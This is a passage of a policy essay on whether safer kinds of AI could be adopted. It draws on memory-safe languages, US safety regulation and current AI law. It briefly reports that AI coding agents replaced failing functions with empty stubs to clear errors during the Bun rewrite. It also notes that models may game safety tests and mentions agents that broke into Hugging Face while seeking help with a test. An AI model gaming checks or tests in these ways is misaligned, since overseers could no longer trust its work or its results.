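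As with formal verification, memory-safe languages mostly shift the burden from users to builders. The NSA warns that just getting a program through a very strict compiler can take considerable work, and that programmers are less efficient while they learn a new language. Rust lets programmers switch off some protections inside blocks marked "unsafe", which they need to do for tasks such as controlling hardware or calling C code. Reviewers can then concentrate on those blocks.

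### What happened on Android

Google's Android team began to prioritise memory-safe languages for new code around 2019. It used Java and Kotlin where it could, and later added Rust for work that would otherwise have needed C or C++. Memory errors accounted for 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024, according to Google (2024). Vander Stoep, a Google engineer, reports in *Rust in Android* (2025) that the share had fallen below 20%.

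The number of memory vulnerabilities fell along with their share, so the share didn't fall just because other kinds of vulnerability became more common. The Hacker News (2025) reports 223 memory vulnerabilities in 2019. Google counted 27 in the first part of 2024 and projected 36 for the full year. Google was also making its existing C and C++ code safer during this time, which may explain some of the decline.

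The difference between the languages is much larger than this decline. Android had about 5 million lines of Rust in 2025, and Google had found one potential memory vulnerability in them, which it fixed before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code.

A rate based on a single vulnerability is very uncertain, and people have had less time to search the Rust code. But even if they found another 49, the rate would be 10 per million lines, a hundredth of the rate for C and C++. The unsafe blocks, which make up about 4% of the Rust code, or 200,000 lines, have also caused less trouble than critics feared. If these lines were as error-prone as C, Google would have expected about 200 vulnerabilities in them.

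Vander Stoep also compares how quickly programmers can get changes accepted:

| Measure | Rust compared with C++ |
|---|---|
| Revisions before a change is ready | About 20% fewer |
| Time in code review | About 25% less |
| Medium and large changes that Google had to undo | About a quarter as many, proportionally |

Google compared changes of similar size by its own Android programmers, many of whom use both languages. The last row may matter most for productivity, because a change that has to be undone can hold up other teams and lead to an investigation.

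But Google measured its own code, and it did not assign work to the languages at random. Programmers may have used Rust mainly for new, self-contained components, while changes in C++ had to fit into older and more complicated code. That could explain part of the difference in review time and rollbacks, but it is much less likely to explain a thousandfold difference in vulnerabilities.

### Why Google did not rewrite everything

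Most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages in 2024. Memory vulnerabilities had nevertheless fallen by more than 80%, because most vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code. As code gets older, people find and fix its errors. If the average lifetime of a vulnerability is λ years, the fraction that remains after t years is roughly

e^(−t/λ)

Google found that vulnerabilities in its own projects last about 2.5 years on average, so five-year-old code should have 7.4 times fewer of them per line than new code. A broader study of open-source software implies a factor of 3.4.

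Suppose that a team adds a million lines of unsafe code every year, containing 1,000 vulnerabilities. If λ, the average lifetime of a vulnerability, is 2.5 years, the number of vulnerabilities settles at 1,000 × 2.5, or 2,500, because the team is then fixing old ones as fast as it adds new ones. The team then switches most of its new work to Rust and adds only 200,000 unsafe lines a year. The number of vulnerabilities falls to about 770 after five years and eventually settles at 500, even though the total amount of unsafe code keeps growing.

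Rewriting old code would be a less efficient use of effort than writing new code in a memory-safe language. Translating a million lines of five-year-old code would remove about 135 vulnerabilities, whereas writing a million new lines in a memory-safe language would prevent 1,000. Translating a large program by hand also tends to take much longer than planned. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains that other programmers keep adding features to the old version, which the team then has to translate too. A project that should take nine months can take two years.

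Writing only new code in Rust works because Rust and C++ code can run in the same program. A team could therefore try Rust on one component and see whether it helped before using it more widely. Google invested in making the two languages easier to combine, including through a $1 million grant to the Rust Foundation.

### Why did companies switch?

Government advice was probably not what started the change, because most of it came later:

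| Date | Adoption | Government guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Android starts to favour safe languages for new code, and Microsoft argues publicly for Rust | |
| 2021 | Android 12 supports Rust | |
| 2022 | Android 13 is the first version with most of its new code in safe languages | The NSA recommends memory-safe languages (November) |
| 2023 | | CISA and its partners ask software makers to publish plans for the switch (December) |
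| 2024 | Memory errors fall to 24% of Android's vulnerabilities | The White House calls on manufacturers to adopt memory-safe languages (February) |
| 2025 | Google adds slightly more Rust than C++ to Android | The NSA and CISA issue further guidance (June) |

The NSA (2022) published its first guidance on memory safety on 10 November, about three months after Android 13 came out. Google (2022) reports that about 21% of the new native code (C, C++ or Rust) in Android 13 was already in Rust. By the time of the White House (2024) report, several other large companies were using Rust too, including, according to CISA, Amazon, Facebook, Microsoft and Mozilla.

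The guidance was also voluntary. NSA (2025) asks organisations to consider whether memory-safe languages are practical for them and says they need not rewrite all their existing code. CPO Magazine notes that this guidance uses Android as a case study, so the government was partly passing on what a company had already learned. That may have helped persuade more cautious companies, but the Android figures cannot show whether it did.

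Memory errors were costing large companies a lot of money, which better explains the first move. Google says it changed course because managing these vulnerabilities was becoming more expensive and complicated. The less safe language also hurt Chrome's performance, because the browser isolates risky code in separate processes, each of which takes up memory. On phones, this forces background apps and tabs to close more often. Sometimes a new process would have used too many resources, and Chrome's developers could not release a planned feature because they had no safe way to run it.

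However, these losses had existed for years without making companies write operating systems in Java. Programmers probably moved to Rust because it was fast. Rust also gave them about as much control over the computer as C++, so they could use it where garbage collection was unacceptable. They could then mix it with old code, which made the switch practical.

Google cannot have started using memory-safe languages mainly to raise productivity, because Vander Stoep calls the higher productivity "the biggest surprise". But it gives companies a good reason to continue. If Google's figures are right, the equivalent of the alignment tax is now negative for much of its new code, even before counting the vulnerabilities it avoids.

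### Can AI translate the old code?

AI may now also be making complete rewrites practical. Bun is a widely used program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a fast language in which programmers manage memory themselves, and his team kept having to fix memory errors. Sumner (2026) describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how AI agents translated all 535,496 lines into Rust in 11 days in May 2026.

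Sumner first spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude. He then tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each file, one copy wrote the translation, at least two others looked for mistakes and another corrected them. The reviewers saw the new code but not the translator's reasoning, and Sumner told them to assume the code was wrong.

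The first complete version did not compile and had about 16,000 errors. Some agents tried to remove errors by replacing the functions that caused them with empty ones, so Sumner changed their instructions. The agents then worked through Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks, until the new version passed on every supported operating system.

| | AI agents | By hand (Sumner's estimate) |
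|---|---|---|
| Time | 11 days | About a year |
| Staff | One engineer supervising | Three engineers |
| Cost of AI | About $165,000 at list prices | None |

The time saved probably mattered more than the money. A team translating Bun by hand would have had to stop adding features and fixing bugs for a year, and Sumner says he would never have accepted that. The Rust version is 2% to 5% faster than the old one in his tests, mainly because the compiler can optimise Rust and C++ code together. It also fixes 128 bugs.

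The translation passed the tests, but Sumner's team later found 19 new bugs, many of them in lines that looked the same in both languages but worked differently. In one case, a line that checked for mistakes also did some necessary work. Rust leaves checks of that kind out of the finished program, so that work no longer happened. Another bug allowed an old error from the Zig code to occur, and the program tried to write past the end of a list. Rust shut the program down instead of letting it overwrite other data.

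Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and sells the model he used, so he has an interest in presenting the project as a success. But the result is in real use. Willison (2026), an independent programmer, examined Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code and confirmed that it contained the Rust version.

Bun was also an unusually good candidate for a rewrite by agents. Its tests were very thorough, and they worked on both versions because they were written in a third language. A company with poorly tested old software would have no comparable way to check the agents' work. About 4% of Bun's new code is still in unsafe blocks, partly because the agents copied the original's structure closely. Sumner expects later changes to reduce this share.

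### What would be different for AI?

Memory-safe languages are, on balance, a discouraging precedent for an alignment moonshot, because their success came so slowly. Dark Reading's *White House Urges Switching to Memory-Safe Languages* (2024) quotes the White House as saying that memory errors had plagued software for 35 years. Ada already prevented many of these errors in the 1980s, and garbage-collected languages prevented them in ordinary applications. But developers of operating systems and browsers mostly kept using C and C++ until a safer language was about as fast. If safer AI took as long to match the performance of less safe AI, it would almost certainly arrive too late.

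Google could also see that the change was working, because it counted vulnerabilities every year and the number fell. A developer that adopted safer AI to prevent a catastrophe might never find out whether one would have happened otherwise, so it would have a harder time justifying the cost to investors.

Switching gradually may be harder too. A team that writes half of its new code in Rust gets roughly half of the benefit, and companies could similarly introduce a gatekeeper one industry at a time, but they can't adopt a brain emulation in parts.

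The most important difference is that a memory error, such as a browser writing past the end of a list, does nothing for the customer. A company that removes the error therefore gives up only the speed or effort that removing it takes. In AI, the dangerous property may be the one that customers want, as with the persistence of GPT-6.1 Astra. Even if safer AI were as fast and cheap as its rivals, a company might have to give up some of what it was selling.

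## When has regulation made industry adopt costlier safety technology?

Programmers adopted Rust once it saved them time with little loss of speed. A safer kind of AI might stay slower or more expensive than its rivals, and a government might then have to make companies use it. The most ambitious way to do this is technology-forcing regulation. Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, define it as setting a standard that existing technology cannot meet, so that an industry bears costs it had been imposing on others.

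Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, distinguish performance standards from technology standards. A performance standard sets a required result, such as a limit on pollution, and lets each company find the cheapest way to meet it. A technology standard requires a particular device or method, which can save companies the cost of searching for one but gives them little reason to improve on it.

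American regulators have tried to make several industries adopt safer technology, with very different results. Carmakers had largely cleaned up their exhausts about ten years after the law required it. Railroads took 12 years to install automatic brakes, airbags took nearly 20 years to become compulsory, and table saws that stop when they touch skin are still optional.

### Cleaner exhausts

Carmakers had little commercial reason to reduce pollution, because a driver who paid for a cleaner car would get only a tiny share of the cleaner air. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the four largest American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls. At the end of 1970 Congress ordered a 90% cut in hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide by the 1975 model year, to 0.41 and 3.4 grams per mile respectively, and a similar cut in nitrogen oxides a year later. Lee Iacocca, a senior Ford executive,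 warned of "irreparable damage to the American economy".

The most promising device was the catalytic converter, which sits in the exhaust system and uses a metal such as platinum to help burn off leftover fuel and carbon monoxide. It was not yet ready in 1972, when five companies asked the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for the one-year delay that the law allowed. The agency looked at results from 500 test cars. Only one had met both limits, and none had been driven the 50,000 miles that the controls had to last.

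The EPA refused the delay anyway, because it predicted that the cars would comply by 1975. Its formula was

emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

For hydrocarbons from Ford's cars, the EPA used a factor of 0.80, which meant the cars would get cleaner with age. The National Academy of Sciences had used 2.5. For a car that emitted 0.30 grams per mile at 4,000 miles, the EPA's factor would give 0.24 grams per mile at 50,000 miles, well within the limit, while the academy's would give 0.75, almost twice the limit.

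The carmakers sued the EPA. In *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted that the agency could predict progress from known devices. But it seriously doubted the assumptions behind this prediction and thought the agency had to show that its method was reliable. The EPA reconsidered in its *Decision of the Administrator on Remand* (1973), and looser interim limits for 1975 followed. Time reported that General Motors' chairman still called himself "dismayed".

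Even the interim limits were strict enough that carmakers fitted converters to 1975 models. Congress later postponed the full cut in hydrocarbons to 1980 and in carbon monoxide to 1981, and relaxed the limit for nitrogen oxides from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile. The EPA also issued a rule to make nearly lead-free petrol generally available by July 1974, because lead stops a converter from working properly.

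The EPA later estimated that the 90% cut added $746 to the cost of a car. New cars are now 99% cleaner than in 1970, according to Resilience's *How California's war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules* (2026), though much of that came from stricter limits in later decades. Iacocca's warning proved wrong. Access Magazine attributes a fifth to a third of the 1967–2001 rise in car prices to regulation of safety, pollution and fuel use, and finds little effect on the industry's performance.

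### The risk of complying first

An EPA official had argued that refusing a delay was the safer mistake, because the agency could relax the limits later if nobody met them. The court also thought that relaxing them later would be unfair to Ford, which seemed to be ahead of General Motors.

If General Motors failed to comply in time, the government would almost certainly relax the rule, because it would never close an industry that about one in seven American jobs depended on. By then Ford would have prepared its factories for the strict limit, and its cars might accelerate worse and use more fuel than those of a competitor that had done less. A carmaker that expected the government to relax the rule therefore had a reason not to get too far ahead of its competitors.

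The court may have exaggerated the fuel problem. In a November 1973 letter reprinted in the Congressional Record, EPA head Russell Train argued that converters would save petrol compared with the pollution controls already in use. But the judges' reasoning still applies wherever compliance makes a product less attractive, as it probably would for a guaranteed-safe AI system.

### Airbags

In 1969, when only 25% to 30% of motorists wore seat belts, the federal government proposed requiring cars to protect people automatically in a crash. The final rule, in 1970, set deadlines of July 1973 for front seats and July 1974 for the rest. Carmakers had to show that a dummy's injuries in a crash at up to 30 miles per hour would stay within set limits. Officials had made clear that they expected carmakers to use airbags.

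General Motors initially led the industry on airbags. It fitted them to 1,000 cars for testing in the 1973 model year and ordered 100,000 sets of sensors, but sold only 10,000 cars with airbags between 1974 and 1976. It then gave up and joined the other carmakers in opposing the rule.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which was responsible for the rule, repeatedly delayed it. A later version would have covered large and medium-sized cars from September 1982 and all cars a year later, according to the appeals court opinion published by Justia, but the agency revoked it in October 1981. By then, manufacturers planned to comply by fitting 99% of their cars with automatic seat belts instead of airbags, according to a case summary by LSD.Law. Because drivers could detach these belts permanently, the agency concluded that the rule's benefit was too uncertain to justify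 a cost of about $1 billion.

Insurers, who pay for injuries, sued the agency. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983) that the agency had acted arbitrarily because it had not adequately explained why it was abandoning the whole requirement. A new rule phased in automatic protection over four years from September 1986, according to a Department of Justice brief.

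Chrysler made airbags standard in all its domestic cars in 1988. One historian of the subject, John Graham, thought that carmakers were mainly responding to customers' growing willingness to pay for safety. Lee and colleagues disagree. They found that companies patented more airbag technology when safety rules cost them more, though they found no such pattern for seat belts. Chrysler's decision also came midway through the phase-in of the regulation, so demand and regulation probably both contributed.

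### Automatic train brakes

Positive train control tracks a train and stops it automatically if the driver makes certain mistakes, such as speeding or entering a section of track where people are working. American accident investigators first asked for a study of automatic control in 1970. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Railroads Successfully Implement Positive Train Control Technology Two Days Before Extended Deadline*, Congress acted only after a collision at Chatsworth, California, killed 25 passengers in 2008.

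Railroads had not installed positive train control everywhere, even though one estimate made it look very profitable. In *Positive Train Control*, Resor, Smith and Patel estimated that the largest freight railroads could equip 99,000 miles of route for $2.3 billion to $4.4 billion, or $23,000 to $44,000 per mile. They put the benefits at $2.2 billion to $3.8 billion a year, so the system might have paid for itself within about two years. Either the estimate was far too optimistic, or much of the benefit would have gone to people other than the railroads' owners.

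The 2008 law set a deadline of the end of 2015. As the deadline approached, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that only one of four major freight railroads expected to meet it. Congress moved the deadline to 2018, and to 2020 for railroads that had made enough progress. When the Department of Transportation set out the terms for the later date, only four railroads reported that they had finished.

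Part of the difficulty was that railroads run trains on one another's tracks, so each company's equipment had to work with everyone else's. The railroads finished on 29 December 2020, two days before the last deadline. By then the system covered all 57,536 required miles, according to Transport Topics.

### The saw that stops

In 1999 an inventor designed a table saw, sold as SawStop, that detects contact with skin and stops the blade. The National Consumers League estimates that blades injure 54,850 Americans a year and cause 4,000 amputations, at a cost of more than $4 billion, according to Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for 'undermining table saw safety standards'*.

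The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) began work on a saw safety rule in 2011 and proposed one in 2017. The rule would have limited the cut to 3.5 millimetres when a test probe moved towards the blade at one metre per second, giving the saw about 3.5 milliseconds to react. The commission revised the proposal in 2023, announced in August 2025 that it was dropping it, and formally withdrew it on 29 September (Federal Register, 2025). Any future rule would need a new proposal.

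Patents were a large part of the problem. The CPSC said it had prevented a monopoly, because the rule would have required technology patented by a single foreign company. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *Advocacy Comments on CPSC's Proposed Safety Standard for Table Saws* (2024), submitted on behalf of small businesses, had objected that the commission had not properly counted the cost of licences.

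The rule was written as a performance standard, so any saw that passed the test would have been legal. But if only one company can pass, a performance standard works much like a technology standard. Lee and colleagues mention the same problem with limits based on a single prototype.

### Why were some industries faster?

| | Requirement | State of the technology | Estimated cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
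| Car exhausts | 90% cut by 1975 and 1976 | One test car within the limits in 1972 | $746 per car | Converters from 1975, full limits for two pollutants by 1981 |
| Airbags | Automatic protection in a 30 mph crash by 1973 and 1974 | In 1,000 test cars by 1973 | About $1 billion for the rule revoked in 1981 | Compulsory after nearly 20 years |
| Train brakes | Automatic control on main lines by 2015 | Under discussion since 1970 | $23,000 to $44,000 per mile | Complete in 2020 |
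| Table saws | Cut no deeper than 3.5 mm | Invented in 1999 | Disputed | Proposal withdrawn in 2025 |

Gerard and Lave compared the first two cases and concluded that the results were explained by how the government carried out the rules, not by differences in cost and complexity. In Lee and colleagues' summary of the argument, carmakers took the EPA more seriously than NHTSA because the EPA needed an act of Congress to grant long delays, whereas NHTSA could postpone its own deadlines.

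Lee and colleagues think this gives too little attention to the technology. A carmaker that can put airbags in a test fleet may still be far from making ones that work in millions of cars. Their own study found that patents on both pollution control and safety rose in the 1970s and 1990s, when rules were getting stricter, and fell in the 1980s. This suggests that regulation can stimulate invention even where it doesn't lead to adoption. But the evidence is weaker for pollution control than for airbags, because pollution-control patents did not rise and fall with the cost of compliance, and other things also changed from decade to decade.

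The train and saw cases give Gerard and Lave some support. Congress wrote the deadlines for exhausts and train brakes into law, and both industries complied, though late. Agencies could revoke or abandon the rules for airbags and saws, and in both cases they did, even though the safer saw had existed for over 25 years. Four cases from one country cannot prove much, and Congress may act mainly when the public is already demanding action. Still, a company deciding whether to invest in a safer product would be sensible to consider who could cancel the requirement.

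### What could a regulator of AI measure?

A limit in grams per mile is convenient because a tester can put every car through the same drive and measure its emissions. The harm also builds up from many small emissions, so an average is meaningful. An AI catastrophe might happen once or never, and nobody can measure its annual rate in advance.

A regulator could instead limit something measured in tests, such as how often a model acts without permission. But a model might look for ways to pass the test, whereas in car emissions testing only the manufacturer might do so. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were looking for help with a test.

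Guaranteed-safe AI comes closer to providing a usable measure because it includes an upper bound on risk. But two developers with different specifications and world models could both report a risk of one in a million and mean different things. A developer under pressure to comply would also be tempted to choose a world model that left out possibilities that would raise the reported risk. A regulator would therefore have to approve the world model and the specification as well as the risk bound. This might be manageable for electricity grids, but probably not for a general-purpose assistant.

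The alternative is a technology standard, such as a rule that every powerful AI system must run behind a gatekeeper. Officials could check compliance fairly easily. But a developer might install a gatekeeper with a very weak specification, much as carmakers planned to install seat belts that drivers could detach.

### How near does the technology have to be?

The EPA was able to force carmakers to adopt the catalytic converter because the technology was already nearly ready. The court distinguished prediction, which rests on known devices, from prophecy. Ordering companies to use guaranteed-safe general AI today would rest on prophecy, while ordering them to use verified controllers for a few well-understood machines might not.

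If a moonshot had already succeeded, this would be much less of a problem, and a regulator could focus on getting the result adopted. The regulator might still have to make sure that whatever else the system needed was available, as the EPA did with lead-free petrol. A verified grid controller, for example, might need better sensors and public models of the network.

Time would be a bigger difficulty. Carmakers needed about two years to prepare a new model for production, so a deadline five years away was demanding, but frontier developers release new models every few months. In five years, they could release many more generations of the less safe technology, and the standard might be irrelevant to the later ones.

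### Would companies believe the threat?

Carmakers installed catalytic converters even though everyone knew the EPA would not use its power to stop them from selling cars. Companies apparently needed to believe only that the government would not excuse them completely. The railroads also gained years because most of them were going to miss the deadline together, but they never got the requirement removed.

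A government might find it even harder to be strict with AI companies, because it would fear losing its lead to another country as well as losing jobs. The US Department of Defense already considers slowness a greater risk than imperfect alignment. A threat of a partial penalty would be more believable than a threat of a shutdown. For example, a regulator could let a company keep selling its existing products but refuse to approve a more capable one.

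Uncertainty about enforcement would hurt the most careful developer, as the judges feared it would hurt Ford. Suppose one company spends a year moving to a safer kind of AI because the law will soon require it. Its competitors do not, and the government relaxes the law when it sees that they cannot comply. The careful company has lost a year and has a weaker product. So each developer would want to know how far the others had got before it started. Carmakers had a similar problem, because a legal settlement after the conspiracy case barred them from sharing research on emissions. Vinsel argues in *Establishing the State of the Art* that this left an information vacuum, so the EPA had to find out for itself what was possible.

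### Who would gain from the rule?

Specialist suppliers stood to make money from cleaner cars. Engelhard produced catalysts, and Corning produced the material that held them. Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2011), in *Linking induced technological change, and environmental regulation*, found that suppliers as well as carmakers innovated in response to the limits. Catalyst and reactor manufacturers also gave the EPA another source of evidence, because they had run 116 of the 500 test cars. Insurers had the strongest interest in the airbag rule, and they revived it after the regulator had given up on it.

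SawStop also stood to gain, but its patents made the rule look like a favour to one company. If a single developer owned the only safe kind of AI, its rivals would make the same complaint, with some justification. A moonshot's funders could prevent this by requiring open publication or cheap licences from the start. Companies that sold verification tools or insured businesses against AI failures would then have reasons to support a rule, without any of them controlling the whole market.

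### Can a government close the market?

The Clean Air Act applied to every new car sold in the United States, wherever the company was based. Volvo, a Swedish company, was the first to ask for a delay. American carmakers therefore did not lose customers at home to foreign companies with dirtier engines. Railroads were even easier to regulate because they could not move their lines abroad.

AI is much harder to contain. Customers can use a model that runs on computers in another country, and anyone who has a copy of a model can run it at home. A government could forbid companies to buy AI that did not meet its standard, which would at least protect compliant developers from having to compete with noncompliant ones for large customers.

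Strict rules in a big market sometimes spread. California can set tighter limits on car emissions than the rest of the country, and in the 1990s carmakers agreed to a federal programme modelled on California's that was stricter than the law required. In return they got stable, more uniform rules across the country. AI companies would have less reason to agree to a similar deal, because switching off a feature for customers in one state is easier than building a second version of a car.

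Even a perfectly closed market would protect a country much less from AI than from exhaust fumes. Los Angeles could clean its air while cars in other countries stayed dirty, because most of its smog came from local traffic. An AI system could cause a catastrophe from any country that allowed it to run, so a government that imposed a large alignment tax at home would still be exposed to developers abroad who did not bear it.

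## Could law or a convincing demonstration make frontier developers switch?

None of the main AI laws in Europe or the United States requires a developer to switch to a different kind of AI. The European Commission can ask a company to withdraw a dangerous model and fine it for refusing. American state laws mostly require documents and reports, and the White House relies on a voluntary accord. If an alignment moonshot succeeded, regulators and courts could demand more under some of these rules, but they probably couldn't require a company to give up most of its product's value.

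### What present law can demand

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They must test a model with state-of-the-art methods, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act does not prescribe a design. A developer can follow an approved code of practice or a European standard, or show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. A mathematical guarantee might count as adequate, but so might good tests of an ordinary model.

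*Article 93* gives the European Commission its strongest power. If an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a large-scale risk, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk. Where necessary and appropriate, it can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offers safety measures, the Commission can make them binding. *Article 101* sets the maximum fine for ignoring such a request at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million.

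If the Commission found today that a model kept breaking into other companies' systems, it would probably ask for better monitoring. If someone had built a gatekeeper that could prove a model would stay within its permissions, the Commission could ask for that. But if the gatekeeper blocked most useful actions, the developer would object that it was not an "appropriate" measure. The law could therefore support an addition to existing AI much more easily than a replacement for it.

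American state laws are weaker. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, which describes these two laws and Illinois's SB 315 as sharing common requirements. A developer can publish a framework and report incidents without changing the kind of AI it builds.

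| Rules | Main duties | Who enforces them | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test models, reduce risks, report incidents | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
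| White House accord | Set up internal controls and audits | Nobody | None |

Six companies signed the one-page White House accord on 29 September 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), they agreed to monitor models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and accept outside audits and board review. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that they later accepted deadlines of 31 December for an external auditor and 31 January 2027 for minimum standards for internal controls. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the accord binding. Even if binding, it would require developers to supervise the present kind of AI more closely, not to switch to a new kind.

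### Bills that could stop a release

American proposals differ on whether the government could block a model. OpenAI's proposal would require a test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates frontier models, before each release. Khan points out that CAISI could not stop the release and that the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. Anthropic's rival proposal resembles aircraft certification and would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests.

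OpenAI's plan also includes a yearly independent audit, but the auditor would mainly check whether a company had followed its own safety framework. A company with an undemanding framework could pass easily. Khan's other main criticism is that there is no agreed way to measure several of the dangers, including loss of control, so the government would have to develop the tests first.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would require audits, safety assessments and incident reports. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). That power would suit an emergency such as the attack on Hugging Face, but it would be much harder to use against an entire type of AI that had caused no catastrophe but lacked a guarantee.

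A more radical bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would pause advanced AI development until Congress creates an agency to protect the public. If the agency accepted a proof of safety as grounds for an exemption, the bill would give companies an enormous incentive to adopt guaranteed-safe AI. But the pause might also end without any requirement for proof.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 and 56 to 44. More than half of voters in an exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. But the poll question combined worries about catastrophe with worries about electricity bills, and President Trump can still veto legislation. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026)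 reports that one of the FRONTIER Act's authors is rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive, which would leave states free to try a stronger rule first.

### Limiting the probability of a catastrophe

A government could instead set a maximum probability of catastrophe and let developers meet it however they liked. Regulators in other industries already set similar limits. Under American aviation guidance, a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system should be expected less than about once in a billion flight hours. The US nuclear regulator's goal is for serious core damage to happen less than once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. With about 100 reactors, that would allow roughly one damaged core per century. A country can survive that, so the limit for an AI catastrophe would have to be much lower.

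Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues that AI developers should likewise have to show that the risk of losing control of their systems is below a very low threshold. In 2023, the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro went further, arguing that mathematical proof is the only route to controllable general AI and that hardware should be built not to run systems that lack such a proof.

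Testing alone could not establish such a small probability. To be 95% confident that the chance of failure per trial is below p, a tester needs about

3 / p

trials without a failure. For p = one in a million, that is three million trials. If the limit is one catastrophe in a million years, the tester would need three million years of safe operation. Running three million copies of a model for one year would not be equivalent, because the copies share the same flaws and might all fail in the same unusual situation.

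Aircraft engineers solve this problem by calculation. If a plane has three independent hydraulic systems and each fails once in 1,000 hours, the chance of all three failing in the same hour is one in a billion. This works because engineers can measure how often each part fails and have good reason to think the failures are independent. A neural network has no parts with known failure rates. If one AI model monitors another, the two may well make the same mistake, especially if they learned from similar data.

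A guaranteed-safe system could in principle meet the limit because it comes with an upper bound on risk. A brain emulation probably could not, because nobody can calculate the probability that a particular person will do something terrible after a year of new experiences. A strict limit would therefore help guaranteed-safe systems and exclude brain emulations, even very safe ones.

No present frontier system could comply with a limit as strict as those in aviation, so opponents can rightly object that such a limit would be a ban. Supporters can reply that governments routinely keep a product, such as a new drug, off the market until its maker shows that it is safe, even when that is difficult. But a government that bans a drug does not fear that a rival country will gain power by selling it.

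Once a moonshot had succeeded, the limit would no longer ban all frontier AI. A legislature could pass it in advance, to take effect only when an independent body confirmed that some system had met it. Existing developers would lose nothing unless someone succeeded. But they would have a strong incentive to dispute the confirmation, and little reason to fund research that could trigger the rule. The law might have to reward the first company to comply, for example by letting it sell its system for a year before anyone else could release a more capable model.

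Confirming a claim of safety would also be difficult. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of assurance for outside audits of AI companies. It calls the first level the best current practice and recommends the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The top two are not yet feasible, and auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. Until they can do that, they cannot certify a risk of one in a million. A machine-checked proof would help, but the auditor would still need to know that the company was running the system the proof described.

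### Liability, insurance and tax

Courts could put some pressure on developers without a new statute. In many American states, someone who sues over a badly designed product has to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. Today a developer can answer that nobody knows how to build a frontier model with a safety guarantee, but that would no longer be true after a successful moonshot.

Courts also do not always accept industry custom as an excuse. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case, two tugboats without working radios missed the weather warnings and lost the barges they were towing in a storm. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owners liable because the sets were cheap and available. A court might treat a safer kind of AI like the radio if its users lost 5% of the benefits, but an AI that lost them 95% would not be a reasonable alternative, so liability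 is most useful when the alignment tax is already small.

Liability also fails for the largest disasters. If a catastrophe did $10 trillion of damage and the company responsible could pay only $1 trillion, it would have to consider only a tenth of the harm. If the catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue. Several bills in Congress would let victims sue over break-ins by AI agents, and liability works well for harms of that size. Other proposals would reduce liability in return for certification, such as an early version of California's SB 813, which would have given some protection in court to developers certified by an approved private body. That could favour a moonshot if only very safe systems qualified, but if ordinary models qualified too, the protection would remove one of the few reasons to switch.

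Insurers could turn the risk of a lawsuit into a regular expense by charging developers more to cover AI without a guarantee. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require their frontier AI suppliers to hold explicit insurance for AI risks. But insurers need a way to estimate those risks and, like developers, cannot pay for a disaster larger than their assets.

In *Racing to Safety*, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel prefer tax incentives, partly because these would not handicap American companies against Chinese ones. They say developers spend tens to hundreds of times as much on making AI powerful as on making it safe. They propose a tax credit for safety research, incentives for customers who buy secure products, and a way to recover the tax benefits from developers whose products turn out to be unsafe.

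For a moonshot, the incentives for customers probably matter more than the research credit. The credit lowers the cost of building a safer system, but the developer still loses sales if the system is worse. If a company that earns $20 billion a year lost 10% of its revenue, the government would have to pay $2 billion a year to make up the loss. For a 95% loss it would have to pay $19 billion a year, and there are several such companies. A subsidy is therefore realistic for a modest alignment tax, or for a short time while a company makes the system cheaper.

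### What would a working example change?

A demonstration can change decisions even if the technology stays the same. In Dalrymple's game, a successful programme would make mutual safety stable by persuading the players that safe AI would take less time and keep more of AI's value than they had thought. Regulators would also learn what they could reasonably require, and buyers what to ask for in a contract.

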